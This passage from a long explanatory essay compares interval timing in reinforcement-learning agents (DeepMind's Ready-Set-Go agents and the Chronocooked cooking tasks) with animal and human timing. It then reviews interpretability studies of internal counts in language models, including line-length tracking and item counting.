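A pigeon's pecks show when it expects food, but not what it used to keep time. An experimenter can run the same kind of test on an artificial neural network and then look inside the network. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues did this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019). They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and gradually makes the rewarded actions more likely. The agents had no language. They received images of a simulated screen and chose small movements of a simulated gaze.

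The two main agents were the same except that one used a recurrent network and the other a feedforward network. A recurrent network passes part of its internal state on to the next moment, which gives it a memory. A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone. Both agents learned the task, even though the feedforward agent would seem unable to time anything.

In *Time Perception*, a 2020 review of timing models, Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur suggest using animal timing tasks to test whether an AI algorithm can use temporal information and, if so, how. The DeepMind study is most useful for the second question because its two agents solved the same task in different ways.

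### One Ready-Set-Go trial

Deverett and colleagues adapted a task that neuroscientists had used with people and monkeys. A trial begins when the agent rests its gaze on a cross at the center of the screen. A "Go" target appears away from the center, and after a short delay a red "Ready" cue flashes. A yellow "Set" cue flashes some time later, and the time between the two flashes is the sample interval. The agent must then wait equally long before its gaze lands on the Go target. The time from the Set flash to the landing is the production interval.

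Sample intervals ran from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or 167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. Suppose the sample is 60 frames, or one second, and the gaze lands 66 frames after the Set flash. The error is 6 frames, and the agent earns a reward if that is within the tolerance. Each trial's sample is chosen at random, so the agent can't rely on one memorized wait, as a rat could if it always found food after 30 seconds.

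The agent received an image and chose a movement at every frame, even while it waited. A language agent waiting 58 minutes for a test suite receives no input and takes no action. A frame in this experiment is therefore more like a language agent's step than a second of clock time.

### How a reward rule can create scalar variability

The tolerance is easy to overlook, but it can decide the result. Deverett and colleagues rewarded a trial if

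|*t*ₚ − *t*ₛ| < *γ*(*α* + *βt*ₛ),

where *t*ₛ is the sample interval and *t*ₚ the production interval. The term *α* is a fixed tolerance in frames, *β* makes the tolerance grow with the interval, and *γ* adjusts the overall difficulty.

If *α* is 0, *β* is 0.2 and *γ* is 1, the agent is rewarded for responses within 2 frames of a 10-frame sample and within 20 frames of a 100-frame sample. Once nearly all its responses fall inside the window, further precision earns almost no extra reward, so training may leave its responses ten times as spread out at the longer interval. This would look like scalar variability but would result from the experimenter's formula.

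In the published reviews from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer raised this objection to *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019). The draft gave a nonzero value for *β*. The team replied that they had accidentally swapped the two symbols, and that *α* was 8 frames and *β* was zero. The published version says they usually used these values, which give the window the same width at every interval.

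The window also narrowed during an episode, which lasted for 50 trials or 300 seconds, whichever came first. *γ* started at 2.5, which allowed errors of up to 20 frames. It fell to 1.5, or 12 frames, after two rewards at a given interval, and to zero after two more. Under the rule as written, the agent could earn no rewards once *γ* reached zero, because no error is smaller than zero, so it could earn at most four rewards per interval in each episode.

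Some animal experiments also use a reward window proportional to the interval. In *Reinforcement regulates timing variability in thalamus*, monkeys earned a reward when their error was a small enough fraction of the target interval. But the objection doesn't apply to the pigeons on fixed-interval schedules, because even a very late peck earned them food, so there was no window to widen.

A fixed window can also shape behaviour. With a tolerance of 20 frames, a wait of 25 frames earns a reward after a sample of 10, 20, 30 or 40 frames. An agent therefore gains little at first by telling these samples apart, and its errors at short intervals may stay large relative to the interval.

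### The recurrent agent's counter

The recurrent agent reproduced all ten trained intervals almost perfectly. It also reproduced untrained intervals, both between and beyond the trained values, so it had learned a general rule rather than memorizing the ten intervals.

To find out how the agent timed intervals, Deverett and colleagues recorded the activity of the 128 units in its memory, a recurrent network called an LSTM. They reduced this activity to its first principal component, the weighted combination of units that captures the most variation. Its value rose steadily from the Ready flash to the Set flash, then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time.

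The process resembles a sandglass turned over at the Set flash. If sand has run for 60 frames, it takes 60 frames to run back, and the same holds for any other number of frames within the glass's capacity. This mechanism would explain why the agent could handle intervals it wasn't trained on. Deverett and colleagues also note that the process closely resembles the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys performing the same kind of task.

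The counter was observed but not altered, so the results do not show directly that it controls the response. The gaze recordings strengthen the case that it does in the first half of the trial. Between Ready and Set, the recurrent agent kept its gaze in a small region near the center, whatever the sample's length, so gaze position carried little information about how long the sample had lasted. After the Set flash, the gaze moved steadily towards the target as the activity fell, so either gaze position or the activity could have guided the landing.

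The result held across large changes to the network. An LSTM with 8 units did about as well as one with 128. Three other kinds of recurrent network also learned the task, two of them with some bias. The agent learned just as well when the team left the LSTM's connections at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the agent. A random recurrent network apparently already contains usable information about how long ago something happened, and the trained parts only need to learn to read it.

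### The feedforward agent's errors

The feedforward agent learned more slowly, was less accurate, and generalized less well to untrained intervals. Its production intervals varied more from trial to trial. They were also biased towards the middle of the range, so the agent waited too long after the shortest samples and not long enough after the longest.

People show the same bias on this task. A standard explanation is that they measure the sample with some error and combine that measurement with rough knowledge of which samples to expect. Suppose a person measures 95 frames, with a standard deviation of 15, and knows that samples are multiples of 10 between 10 and 100. The true value could be 80 but not 110, so the guess that minimizes the average squared error is about 89. Deverett and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the feedforward agent. It assumes a measurement with scalar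 noise, then a best guess, then production with scalar noise, and it roughly reproduced the agent's averages. They acknowledge that such models are poorly identifiable, meaning that quite different settings can fit the same data. The fit describes the shape of the errors but is weak evidence that the agent measured, estimated and produced in three stages.

The spread of the production intervals grew with the sample. At the reviewer's suggestion, the team fitted the curve

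*σ* = *a* + *bT*ᶜ,

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *T* the sample interval. The best value for the exponent *c* was 0.7, between the 0.5 expected from independent pulses and the 1 expected under scalar variability. The team told the reviewers that the data were also compatible with an exponent around 1. The published paper calls the relationship slightly sub-linear and says that it approximates scalar variability.

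That description overstates the growth because it leaves out the constant *a*. In the paper's graph, the standard deviation rises only from about 16 to 22 frames while the interval grows tenfold. Growth in proportion to the interval would have raised it to 160 frames, and growth with the 0.7 power of the interval would have raised it to about 80.

| Pattern, starting from a spread of 16 frames at *T* = 10 | Spread at *T* = 100 | Slope on logarithmic axes |
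|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 16 | 0 |
| Feedforward agent, read roughly from the graph | 22 | 0.14 |
| Independent pulses | 51 | 0.5 |
| Pure 0.7 power | 80 | 0.7 |
| Scalar variability | 160 | 1 |

Most of the agent's error was the same size at every interval, and a smaller part grew with the interval. As the interval lengthened, the spread relative to the sample interval fell from about 1.6 to 0.22. Like people and monkeys, the agent showed a spread that grew with the interval and a pull towards the mean, but its coefficient of variation was not close to constant. The fixed reward window may have contributed to the large constant error, but the study did not test this by varying the window.

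### Telling time from gaze position

A feedforward network cannot store the time of the Ready flash. Given the same image, it chooses among actions with the same probabilities, whether 5 frames have passed or 50. It can time an interval only if something in the image changes as time passes, and during the wait the main change is in the direction of the agent's gaze.

The recorded gaze paths show how the agent used this. After the Ready flash, its gaze followed much the same path on every trial. Each image led the network to make the next movement, which produced the next image. When the Set flash came, the gaze left this path and followed a second regular path to the Go target. The longer the sample, the further the gaze had traveled before it left the first path, and the longer the rest of its route took.

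Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gaze moves one small unit per frame. It will be 30 units along the first path if the Set flash comes after 30 frames, and 80 units along if the flash comes after 80. If the second path, from that point to the target, takes about as many frames as the first, the agent reproduces both intervals without storing a number. The second path must also pass through different places from the first, or nothing would indicate to the network that the Set flash had occurred once it had vanished.

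Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, as when ants follow a scent trail. Here the agent leaves the trace for itself, in the position of its gaze. When the team computed the reinforcement learning updates over chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent performed much worse while the recurrent agent was unaffected, which suggests that the feedforward agent's strategy was hard to learn.

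The agent's behaviour closely parallels behavioural theories of animal timing. Rats trained to reach a reward after a fixed interval on a moving treadmill used the treadmill's length and motion in much the same way, and timed less accurately when the task prevented this routine. In *A behavioral integration mechanism underlies action timing*, Strassman, Cai and Zhang (2026) changed how many actions mice performed while waiting, which shifted the mice's timing accordingly.

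The reviewer who questioned the tolerance proposed the obvious control of making the agents hold their gaze near the center until the Set flash, and predicted that only the feedforward agent would fail. The team had tried a fixation requirement, but none of the agents learned, probably because random exploration almost never holds the gaze still long enough to discover a reward. Agents trained without the requirement and then tested under it couldn't keep their gaze still either, so the control couldn't separate the two mechanisms. Another reviewer pointed out that moving the Go target would prevent the agents from relying on a learned path, but the agents also failed to learn with randomly placed targets. The case that the feedforward agent times intervals by moving its gaze therefore rests on the recorded paths and on the network's design, which leaves it hardly any other way to keep time.

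### Noisy timing without an internal clock

The recurrent agent had an internal clock, and its timing was almost exact, like that of the exact counter among the noise signatures. The feedforward agent had no internal clock, but its responses looked more like an animal's. A psychologist who knew the pigeon data and saw only the response times might credit it with a clock. Researchers therefore can't infer an internal clock from a spread that grows with the interval, or rule one out because an agent's timing is near-perfect.

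The DeepMind team found the two mechanisms because it recorded what the agents did during the wait as well as when they responded. A language agent's timing is similarly ambiguous, because the agent could track time using its growing transcript, as the feedforward agent did using its gaze path. An experimenter can shorten or pad the transcript while holding the number of completed steps fixed, which is a cleaner manipulation than any the DeepMind team made with gaze.

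Timing was also the agents' only task. Google DeepMind published Ready-Set-Go in October 2019 together with tasks for temporal bisection, discrimination and production, all in the same bare setting (*Releases*, 2020). Deverett and colleagues wanted to know whether their findings would carry over to richer tasks in which timing is necessary but not the main goal. *Chronocooked* (2026) has since tested reinforcement learning agents on timing in cooking tasks.

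## The Chronocooked cooking tasks for reinforcement learning agents

The agents in the 2019 study could earn rewards only by reproducing an interval, so success showed that they could time. But many tasks can be done well without keeping time. *Chronocooked* puts the fixed-interval schedule and temporal bisection into a small cooking game with no visible timer. A team based mainly at Ghent University trained reinforcement learning agents on the game and compared their timing with that of animals and people.

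### Making one soup

The agent moves around a grid of at most 15 squares that contains an onion dispenser, an oven and a delivery counter. At each step it can wait, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is next to it. In the fixed-interval task, it fetches an onion and puts it in the oven, which starts a hidden timer. Interacting with the oven has no effect until the target duration (for example, 12 steps) has passed. After that, the agent can take out the soup at any time and carry it to the counter. The episode ends when the agent delivers the soup, or after 200 steps.

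The agent's input gives the layout, its position, what it is carrying and whether the oven is on, but nothing in the input changes when the soup is ready. A delivery earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so good timing is not rewarded directly. The training algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per step, which gives the agent a reason to collect the soup promptly. Unlike a pigeon, which spends effort on an early peck, the agent loses nothing by checking too early, because interacting takes no more effort than waiting.

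The team compared three kinds of network. The CNN (convolutional neural network) processes the current grid much like an image and has no memory. The LSTM, the kind of recurrent network the DeepMind team also used, has learned gates that control what its memory keeps. The CTRNN (continuous-time recurrent neural network) has memory units whose activity drifts gradually towards new values, somewhat like that of biological neurons. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units, and the team trained each model four times from different random starting values. "LSTM125" below means an LSTM with 125 units.

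### Solving the task without timing it

The best policy in the fixed-interval task is to put the onion in the oven and then interact with the oven at every step until the soup comes out. The agent then collects the soup as soon as possible, whether the target is 4 steps or 24, without tracking how long it has waited. An agent without an LSTM followed this policy in an earlier version of the game, described in *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025).

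The number of soups delivered therefore does not measure timing. The Ghent team instead measured the "first oven check", the hidden timer's reading when the agent begins the unbroken run of interactions that ends with the soup. If the target is 12 steps and the agent interacts at steps 10, 11 and 12, its first oven check is 10. An agent that checks constantly has a first oven check of 0. The measure resembles the break point in pigeons.

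One weakness of the measure is that it ignores any check that the agent breaks off. An agent that alternated between checking and waiting, with checks at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, would have its first oven check recorded at step 12 for a 12-step target without timing anything. But such an agent could never score below the target, and most of the averages in the results are below it.

### Fixed routines and internal state

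An agent that waits could be relying on a routine, such as walking a set path and checking the oven at the end. To detect this, the team started episodes from different squares and counted the distinct sequences of actions the agent performed while the soup cooked. A count close to one means that the agent repeated the same sequence wherever it started, so it could be using the sequence to measure time. *Chronocooked* treats a high count as a sign that the agent tracks time internally.

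A high count of distinct sequences is weaker evidence than a low one. In the paper's example of two distinct sequences, an agent moves up and down when it starts from one square and left and right when it starts from another. Both sequences could be routines the agent uses to time the wait, and an agent with a dozen such routines would have the same count as one with an internal clock. Interfering with the movements would be a better test, as it was with rats and pigeons. If an experimenter blocked one move halfway through the wait and the agent still checked at the usual time, it could not be using the routine to time the wait.

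### Results for six targets

The team trained the models on targets of 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 steps. The table gives the average time of the first oven check, with the coefficient of variation (CV) in parentheses for the larger recurrent networks.

| Target | LSTM125 | LSTM256 | CTRNN125 | CTRNN256 | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.98 (0.13) | 3.96 (0.17) | 2.52 (0.57) | 1.97 (0.83) | 0.06 |
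| 6 | 5.62 (0.22) | 5.90 (0.12) | 3.71 (0.51) | 4.56 (0.23) | 0.06 |
| 9 | 9.02 (0.11) | 8.67 (0.11) | 2.86 (1.12) | 6.78 (0.32) | 0.81 |
| 12 | 11.46 (0.19) | 11.96 (0.12) | 7.14 (0.51) | 8.83 (0.37) | 0.00 |
| 18 | 18.19 (0.13) | 17.12 (0.09) | 13.03 (0.28) | 12.53 (0.23) | 0.75 |
| 24 | 22.75 (0.12) | 23.73 (0.09) | 18.92 (0.22) | 16.92 (0.24) | 0.81 |

On average, the larger LSTMs began checking within 1.3 steps of every target. The larger CTRNNs began earlier, but their average starting step also rose with the target, except for a dip in CTRNN125 at 9 steps. These four networks used many different action sequences. The CNN began checking almost from the start and used few sequences. The networks with 8 units were erratic, and at some targets they did not learn to deliver soup in any of their four training runs.

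The recurrent agents waited even though checking early had no penalty, probably because of what training can reinforce. When the CNN is next to the oven, its input is the same 2 steps into the cooking as 12 steps in, so training that makes the successful interaction more likely also makes every earlier one more likely. A recurrent network's memory differs between those two moments, so it can learn to interact late without also learning to interact early. If this explanation is right, a late first check is good evidence that the network's memory carries information about elapsed steps, but an early one is poor evidence that it doesn't, since the agent loses nothing by checking early.

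The team also built a version in which the agent can take the soup out at any moment but earns the full reward only within a set window. Different oven signals indicate different target times. Here, 83% of CTRNN runs and 42% of LSTM runs mastered five targets, while the CNN never mastered more than one. When the team allowed no tolerance, the CTRNNs failed even with a single target. The best results without tolerance came from two runs of the smallest LSTM, which used fewer distinct action sequences than the larger LSTMs. Routines may therefore be more exact than internal timing, though two runs are very weak evidence.

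### Why no network counted as scalar

*Chronocooked* sets three requirements for scalar variability, and no model met all of them. The average response must increase linearly with the target and stay close to it, the standard deviation must increase linearly with the average response, and the coefficient of variation (CV) must stay constant.

LSTM256 failed the test for a constant coefficient of variation (CV), which fell from 0.17 to 0.09 as the target rose sixfold. On logarithmic axes, its standard deviation rises with its average at a slope of about 0.66, between the slopes expected for independent pulses (0.5) and scalar variability (1). LSTM125 came closest to passing, with a slope of about 0.87 and no clear trend in its CV, but its averages differed significantly from the targets at 6 and 24 steps.

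Requiring the average to match the target is stricter than the rule for animals. Gibbon counted Schneider's pigeons' timing as scalar because their break point always came at about the same fraction of the interval. CTRNN256 was similarly regular at targets of 6 steps and above, where it began checking 70 to 76% of the way through. In their review *Scalar properties in human timing* (2007), Wearden and Lejeune found that people don't always meet the scalar requirements either.

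The test for a constant CV, on the other hand, is too easy to pass. An agent passes if its CV is not significantly correlated with the target, and with only six targets, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. CTRNN125 passed although its CV ranged from 0.22 to 1.12. LSTM256 failed because its CV fell so smoothly that the trend was significant even with six points. The Ghent team acknowledges that most of its measures can show a departure from human-like timing but can't confirm a match.

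A more basic problem is that the standard deviation includes differences between networks. A pigeon's CV describes how much one bird varies from trial to trial, but each average in the table combines up to 48 episodes, from 12 starting squares in each of four separately trained networks. If the four networks had learned to count exactly 10, 11, 12 and 13 steps, the pooled standard deviation would be about 1.1 steps, although none of the networks ever varied. Even a constant CV in these data would therefore not have shown that any single agent had scalar variability.

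### Bisection with two delivery counters

In the bisection task, the kitchen has two delivery counters. The oven cooks for either a short or a long interval, chosen at random, and then visibly switches to "ready". The agent earns a point only if it takes the soup to the counter that matches the interval. Constantly checking the oven doesn't help here, because the agent must know how long the soup cooked. After training, the team tested the agents on every duration from 1 step to 4 steps beyond the long interval.

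The team used 14 pairs of intervals, ranging from 6 and 8 steps to 2 and 32. A run counted as successful if the share of "long" deliveries rose steadily with duration, or at least clearly separated the two trained intervals. LSTM125 succeeded in 100% of runs, LSTM256 in 97.9%, CTRNN256 in 93.8% and CTRNN125 in 75%. LSTM8 and CTRNN8, the two smallest recurrent networks, are also listed at 100%, but this counts only the runs that learned to deliver soup, which were 22.2% of LSTM8 runs and 16.7% of CTRNN8 runs.

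The CNN delivered soup in every run but succeeded at bisection in only 8.3% of them. *Chronocooked* attributes the 2019 feedforward agent's success to its learning method, temporal-difference learning, but that agent used its gaze position as a clock, which is a simpler explanation. A CNN could use its position in the kitchen the same way, but such a small grid offers few positions.

The larger recurrent networks produced S-shaped curves, as people and animals do. Averaging could have made these curves smoother. If four agents switched abruptly from "short" to "long" at 6, 7, 8 and 9 steps, their average would still climb gradually. The team also plotted a curve for each run, but each of these combines episodes from 11 starting squares, so averaging could have smoothed them too.

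### Comparison with 148 human experiments

The Ghent team judged whether the choices were human-like using regularities from *Human performance on the temporal bisection task* (Kopec and Brody, 2010), which pooled 148 experiments from 18 studies. One measure is the Weber ratio, the difference between the durations called long on 75% and 25% of trials, divided by the bisection point. It is twice the Weber fraction that Meck and Church used for rats, and a larger value means coarser discrimination. In the table, *r* is the correlation with the quantity named in the row.

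| Measure | People | LSTM | CTRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection point ÷ arithmetic mean, as the long/short ratio grows | Just below 1, falling to about 0.9 | About 1, then falling much further | Below 1, then falling much further |
| Bisection point ÷ geometric mean, as the long/short ratio grows | Below 1, then above it (*r* = 0.88) | Rises weakly, to about 1.2 at most (*r* = 0.31) | Rises weakly, to about 1.2 at most (*r* = 0.25) |
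| Weber ratio, as the long/short ratio grows | Rises (*r* = 0.32) | Rises (*r* = 0.67) | Rises (*r* = 0.56) |
| Weber ratio, as both intervals lengthen in proportion | No trend | No significant trend | Rises for pairs with a ratio of 3 (*r* = 0.64) |

The agents' bisection points were near the geometric mean or somewhat above it, while people's are closer to the arithmetic mean. The two means are almost identical for intervals of 6 and 8 steps, so the difference shows only in widely spaced pairs. For 2 and 32 steps, the geometric mean is 8 and the arithmetic mean is 17. If the human pattern extends that far, people would switch from "short" to "long" at about 15 steps, and the agents at 10 or earlier.

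In this respect the agents resemble rats and pigeons more than people, but this doesn't show that they time intervals the way rats do. During training, any switching point between the two intervals earns full reward, so the exact point depends on how the network generalizes. For example, a single memory unit could start at 0 and approach 1 as 1 − e^(−*t*/10), where *t* is the number of steps. It would reach 0.18 after 2 steps and 0.96 after 32. It would reach the value halfway between those, 0.57, at 8.4 steps, which is close to the geometric mean, without keeping time on a logarithmic scale or comparing ratios. The time constant of 10 was chosen to produce this result, and the paper does not examine the networks' internal activity.

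The human benchmark is less certain than a single figure suggests. *Human performance on the temporal bisection task* needed a two-step decision model to account for all the regularities in people's responses, so those regularities may reflect how people decide as much as how they perceive time. According to *Temporal bisection is influenced by ensemble statistics of the stimulus set*, the meta-analysis left open whether people bisect nearer the geometric or the arithmetic mean. Ren, Allenmark and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic encoding of ensemble time intervals*, point out that the spacing of the test durations can also shift people's bisection points. People can adjust to the durations during a test, but a network whose training has ended can do so only if its memory carries over from one episode to the next. This could explain some of the difference between people and agents, even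 if they represent time in the same way.

The team interprets the agents' higher correlations in the third row as a steeper loss of precision. But a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, and points that follow a line closely can have a shallow slope.

The last row gives the results for Weber's law, which the CTRNN violated for pairs with a ratio of 3. Its discrimination became coarser, relative to the bisection point, as the intervals grew longer. In the fixed-interval task, the same architecture's CV had tended to fall with longer targets, so the two tasks don't show one consistent kind of timing error. Both tests of Weber's law also cover a narrow range, so finding no violation in the LSTM is weak support for the law. Only four pairs have a ratio of 3, from 3 and 9 steps to 7 and 21, and only four have a ratio of 2, whereas Dews's pigeons timed intervals that differed a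 hundredfold.

### Timing alongside other work

An agent in a realistic task may have to track several things at once. One version of the bisection task had up to three ovens, one started by the agent and the others by the game at random times. Agents succeeded on 79% of the bisections with two ovens but only about 25% with three, where they did best on the oven they had started themselves. Agents mastered three ovens in 56% of runs when all the ovens started together, but in none when the starts were staggered. A single running count would be enough for ovens that start together, while staggered starts require several counts or a memory of when each oven started.

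Pednekar and colleagues distracted an agent with a number task while it cooked. For the first four steps of cooking, a counter showed numbers from 1 to 10. The agent earned a point each time it interacted with a number below 5 or waited when the number was higher. At all four targets, from 7 to 10 steps, agents with the number task began checking the oven later than agents without it. People also produce longer intervals when they are busy with something else, which psychologists often explain as the result of dividing attention between the two tasks.

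The agents' delay may instead come from differences in what they had to learn. Each had the same 100,000 training steps, but those with the number task had two things to learn and could earn points without making soup. At the 10-step target, the agent with the number task made only about 53% as many soups as the agent without it. The comparison also uses only one trained agent for each task and target. Testing each agent over 25 episodes shows that these particular networks differed, but not how much of the difference would remain after retraining.

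The researchers also looked for a timing mechanism inside the LSTMs. They found complex oscillations that restarted after each delivery, but no steady counter like the one in the 2019 recurrent agent. They suggest that the counter may be missing because timing was only one part of making soup and earned no immediate reward.

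## Counts found inside language models

The Ghent team found no steady counter inside its cooking agents. Language models are much larger networks of a different design, and researchers have found running counts inside them of characters in a line, items in a list, and tokens still to be written. The models acquired these counts without training on timing tasks, so an agent built on such a model might also have acquired a count of its steps.

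### Readable and used

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer it holds a vector of several thousand numbers for that token, which is the token's internal state at that layer. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on such states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates a count as

*ĉ* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the internal state. The researchers choose *w* and *b* to fit examples whose counts they know, then check the probe on examples it has not seen. The language model itself stays as it was.

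The check on new examples matters because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit a few dozen counts perfectly even if the states contain no information about them. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) therefore tested their probes only on counts they had left out of the fitting.

A probe that passes this check shows that the count can be read from the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. In the 2019 study, for example, the random recurrent network's timing information had no effect until the rest of the agent learned to use it. To find out whether a model uses a readable quantity, researchers change the internal state and see whether the output changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes one way to do this, called activation patching. Researchers run the model on two inputs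 and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the run that the part was copied from, the model's later computation depends on that part.

A model may represent a duration in one place and use it in another. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models descriptions of an awaited event and varied only its timing, from tomorrow to 500 years ahead. The models' internal states closely followed the logarithm of the delay. But the attention heads (parallel units that carry out attention within a layer) that represented the delay most strongly were almost entirely different from those that controlled it. The delays, like the calendar years in the similarity ratings, were stated in the text and were unrelated to how long the model had been working.

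### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, is the most detailed account of a count inside a language model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width.

Many emails, court rulings and program files have lines wrapped at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to judge whether the next word fits on the current line, although tokens do not come with their length in characters. In the team's main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. When the team rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model put the breaks in the right places with high probability by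 the third line.

The team searched for the count among 10 million features, recurring patterns in the model's internal activity that an algorithm extracts. Ten features responded to the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so the features active at any moment indicate the count. Place cells in the brains of mammals indicate an animal's position in a similar way.

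Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the internal states at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This doesn't mean that the model stores the count along a straight line, because a linear probe can also work on a curve, just as height alone tells you which step of a spiral staircase you are on. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of about 5 characters. A second set of probes, which used logistic regression to choose among the 150 possible counts, had the same typical error.

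A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart in a compact space, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable. The model can also rotate a curve. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the width of the line of text. These heads then respond most strongly when the line of text is nearly full. One such head alone would respond about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two cases.

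This count can be read from the model's state, and two experiments showed that the model also uses it. In the first, the team moved the model to a different point on the curve in the aluminum example by subtracting the average state for 42 characters and adding the average state for another count. They did this in three early layers, with a matching change at the token before. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when they confined it to the six dimensions. In the second, they deleted the six dimensions, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

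At each token, attention heads in the model's first layer attend to the last line break and make a rough estimate of how many tokens have passed, at about four characters each. They correct this estimate for long or short tokens, and heads in the next layer refine it. The model makes a fresh estimate each time from text that is still in view, rather than adding up characters one by one as the accumulator in Gibbon's theory adds up pulses. The estimate depends on finding the right starting mark.

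This dependence makes the count easy to disturb. The team inserted the string @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. In files that record changes to program code, @@ is a delimiter, and a count of characters might sensibly start from it. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to the @@, and the model predicted the next line break less well. Of 180 two-character strings that the team tried, most lowered the probability of a break only moderately, but a few, mostly ones that looked like code or delimiters, lowered it a lot. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to lower the probability more.

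### Wider ranges for larger counts

Features for larger counts cover wider ranges, which is the finding closest to the animal data. The logistic probes broaden in the same way. Brains' representations of numbers widen similarly, and this widening could produce scalar variability.

Suppose a feature's activity rises from 0 to 1 over a range of *r* characters, and random noise typically shifts the activity by *ε*. One extra character changes the activity by 1/*r*, so the noise causes an error of about *εr* characters. With *ε* = 0.1, the error is about 1 character for a range of 10 characters and 4 characters for a range of 40. If the ranges grew in proportion to the count and the noise stayed the same, the error would also grow in proportion to the count.

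Neither condition is established. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening as slow, and they did not study how the model deals with uncertainty in its count. The probes' typical error of 5 characters is a single figure for all counts, so it cannot be used to calculate a CV. The probes also read an early layer, and later layers sharpen the representation, so the model's own line breaks may be more accurate than the probes.

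To call this scalar variability in behaviour, an experimenter would need to measure the model's errors at several counts. One could wrap text at 20, 40 and 80 characters and choose next words that fit or overrun by a few characters. The spread of the model's errors would be the range of overruns over which it goes from rarely breaking the line to almost always breaking it. Spreads of 1, 2 and 4 characters would be scalar, while 1, 1.4 and 2 would suggest independent errors. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the model predicted line breaks correctly at seven widths from 20 to 140 characters, but those figures do not give the size of a miscount, and some failures come from guessing the wrong next word.

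### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan measured errors at many counts in a different task. They gave 205 language models a string of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. For each model, they found the length up to which it gave the exact count more than half the time. The median length was 50 items and the highest was 627.

The models' errors are unlike an animal's. An animal-like counter with a CV of 0.10 would be exactly right about 68% of the time at 5 items, 20% at 20 and 8% at 50. The models were right nearly every time up to a limit. Claude Fable 5, for example, made only a few isolated errors up to 317 items. Accuracy then fell from above 80% to below 20%, typically within a range a tenth as wide as the limit. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were off by a fixed amount, sometimes exactly 100, or were a round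 number that the model gave repeatedly. Of the four noise signatures, the models' errors resemble the exact counter's up to the limit and match none beyond it.

Letting the models reason in writing before they answered did not help overall. Across 77 models tested both ways, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical, so a model that writes "20 so far" can't tell which item it had reached. This limit may not apply to an agent's steps, because they usually involve different commands and results, and the agent could number them in its reasoning.

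Dai and Fan then looked for the count inside six models with public weights. Linear probes could read it at all four depths they examined, with R² between 0.94 and 0.999 for counts below each model's limit. At the final token, just before the model answers, they changed the count that the probe read to a range of other values, and the answer stayed the same in almost every case. When they instead copied in the entire final-layer state from a prompt with a different count, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer. The final-layer state therefore contained the answer, but the model did not get it from the direction the probe had found.

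They next changed the count earlier in the text. At every item from a chosen point onward, they replaced the part of the model's internal state that carried the running count with the same part for a count up to 8 higher or lower. If the model relied fully on this running count, raising it by 4 would raise the answer by 4, a shift of 1 per item. The table shows the shift at each model's most responsive layer, along with two controls.

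| Model | Count changed at the items | Random change of the same size | Count changed at the final token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The answers moved by at most about half of the change to the count in the first three models, and hardly moved in the other three. Those three may use the count at a layer between the four that Dai and Fan tested, or through a route that the edit did not affect. Editing only the final token would have led a researcher to conclude that none of the six models uses its count. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use its count, unless the intervention covers many places.

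A further experiment shows models carrying a count forward. Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length, left the text unchanged, and added more items. Suppose the text had 30 items, the transplanted states came from a sequence of 40, and 5 more items followed. A model that reread the text would answer 35, while one that continued from the transplanted count would answer 45. The three responsive models gave exactly the answer expected from the transplanted count in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. The same edit shifted Gemma's immediate answers towards the transplanted state in a task about objects that swap places. With written reasoning switched on, Gemma went back over the text and undid the edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases. Agents usually reason in writing, so they too may reconstruct a count from the transcript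 when they need one.

### Progress through a response

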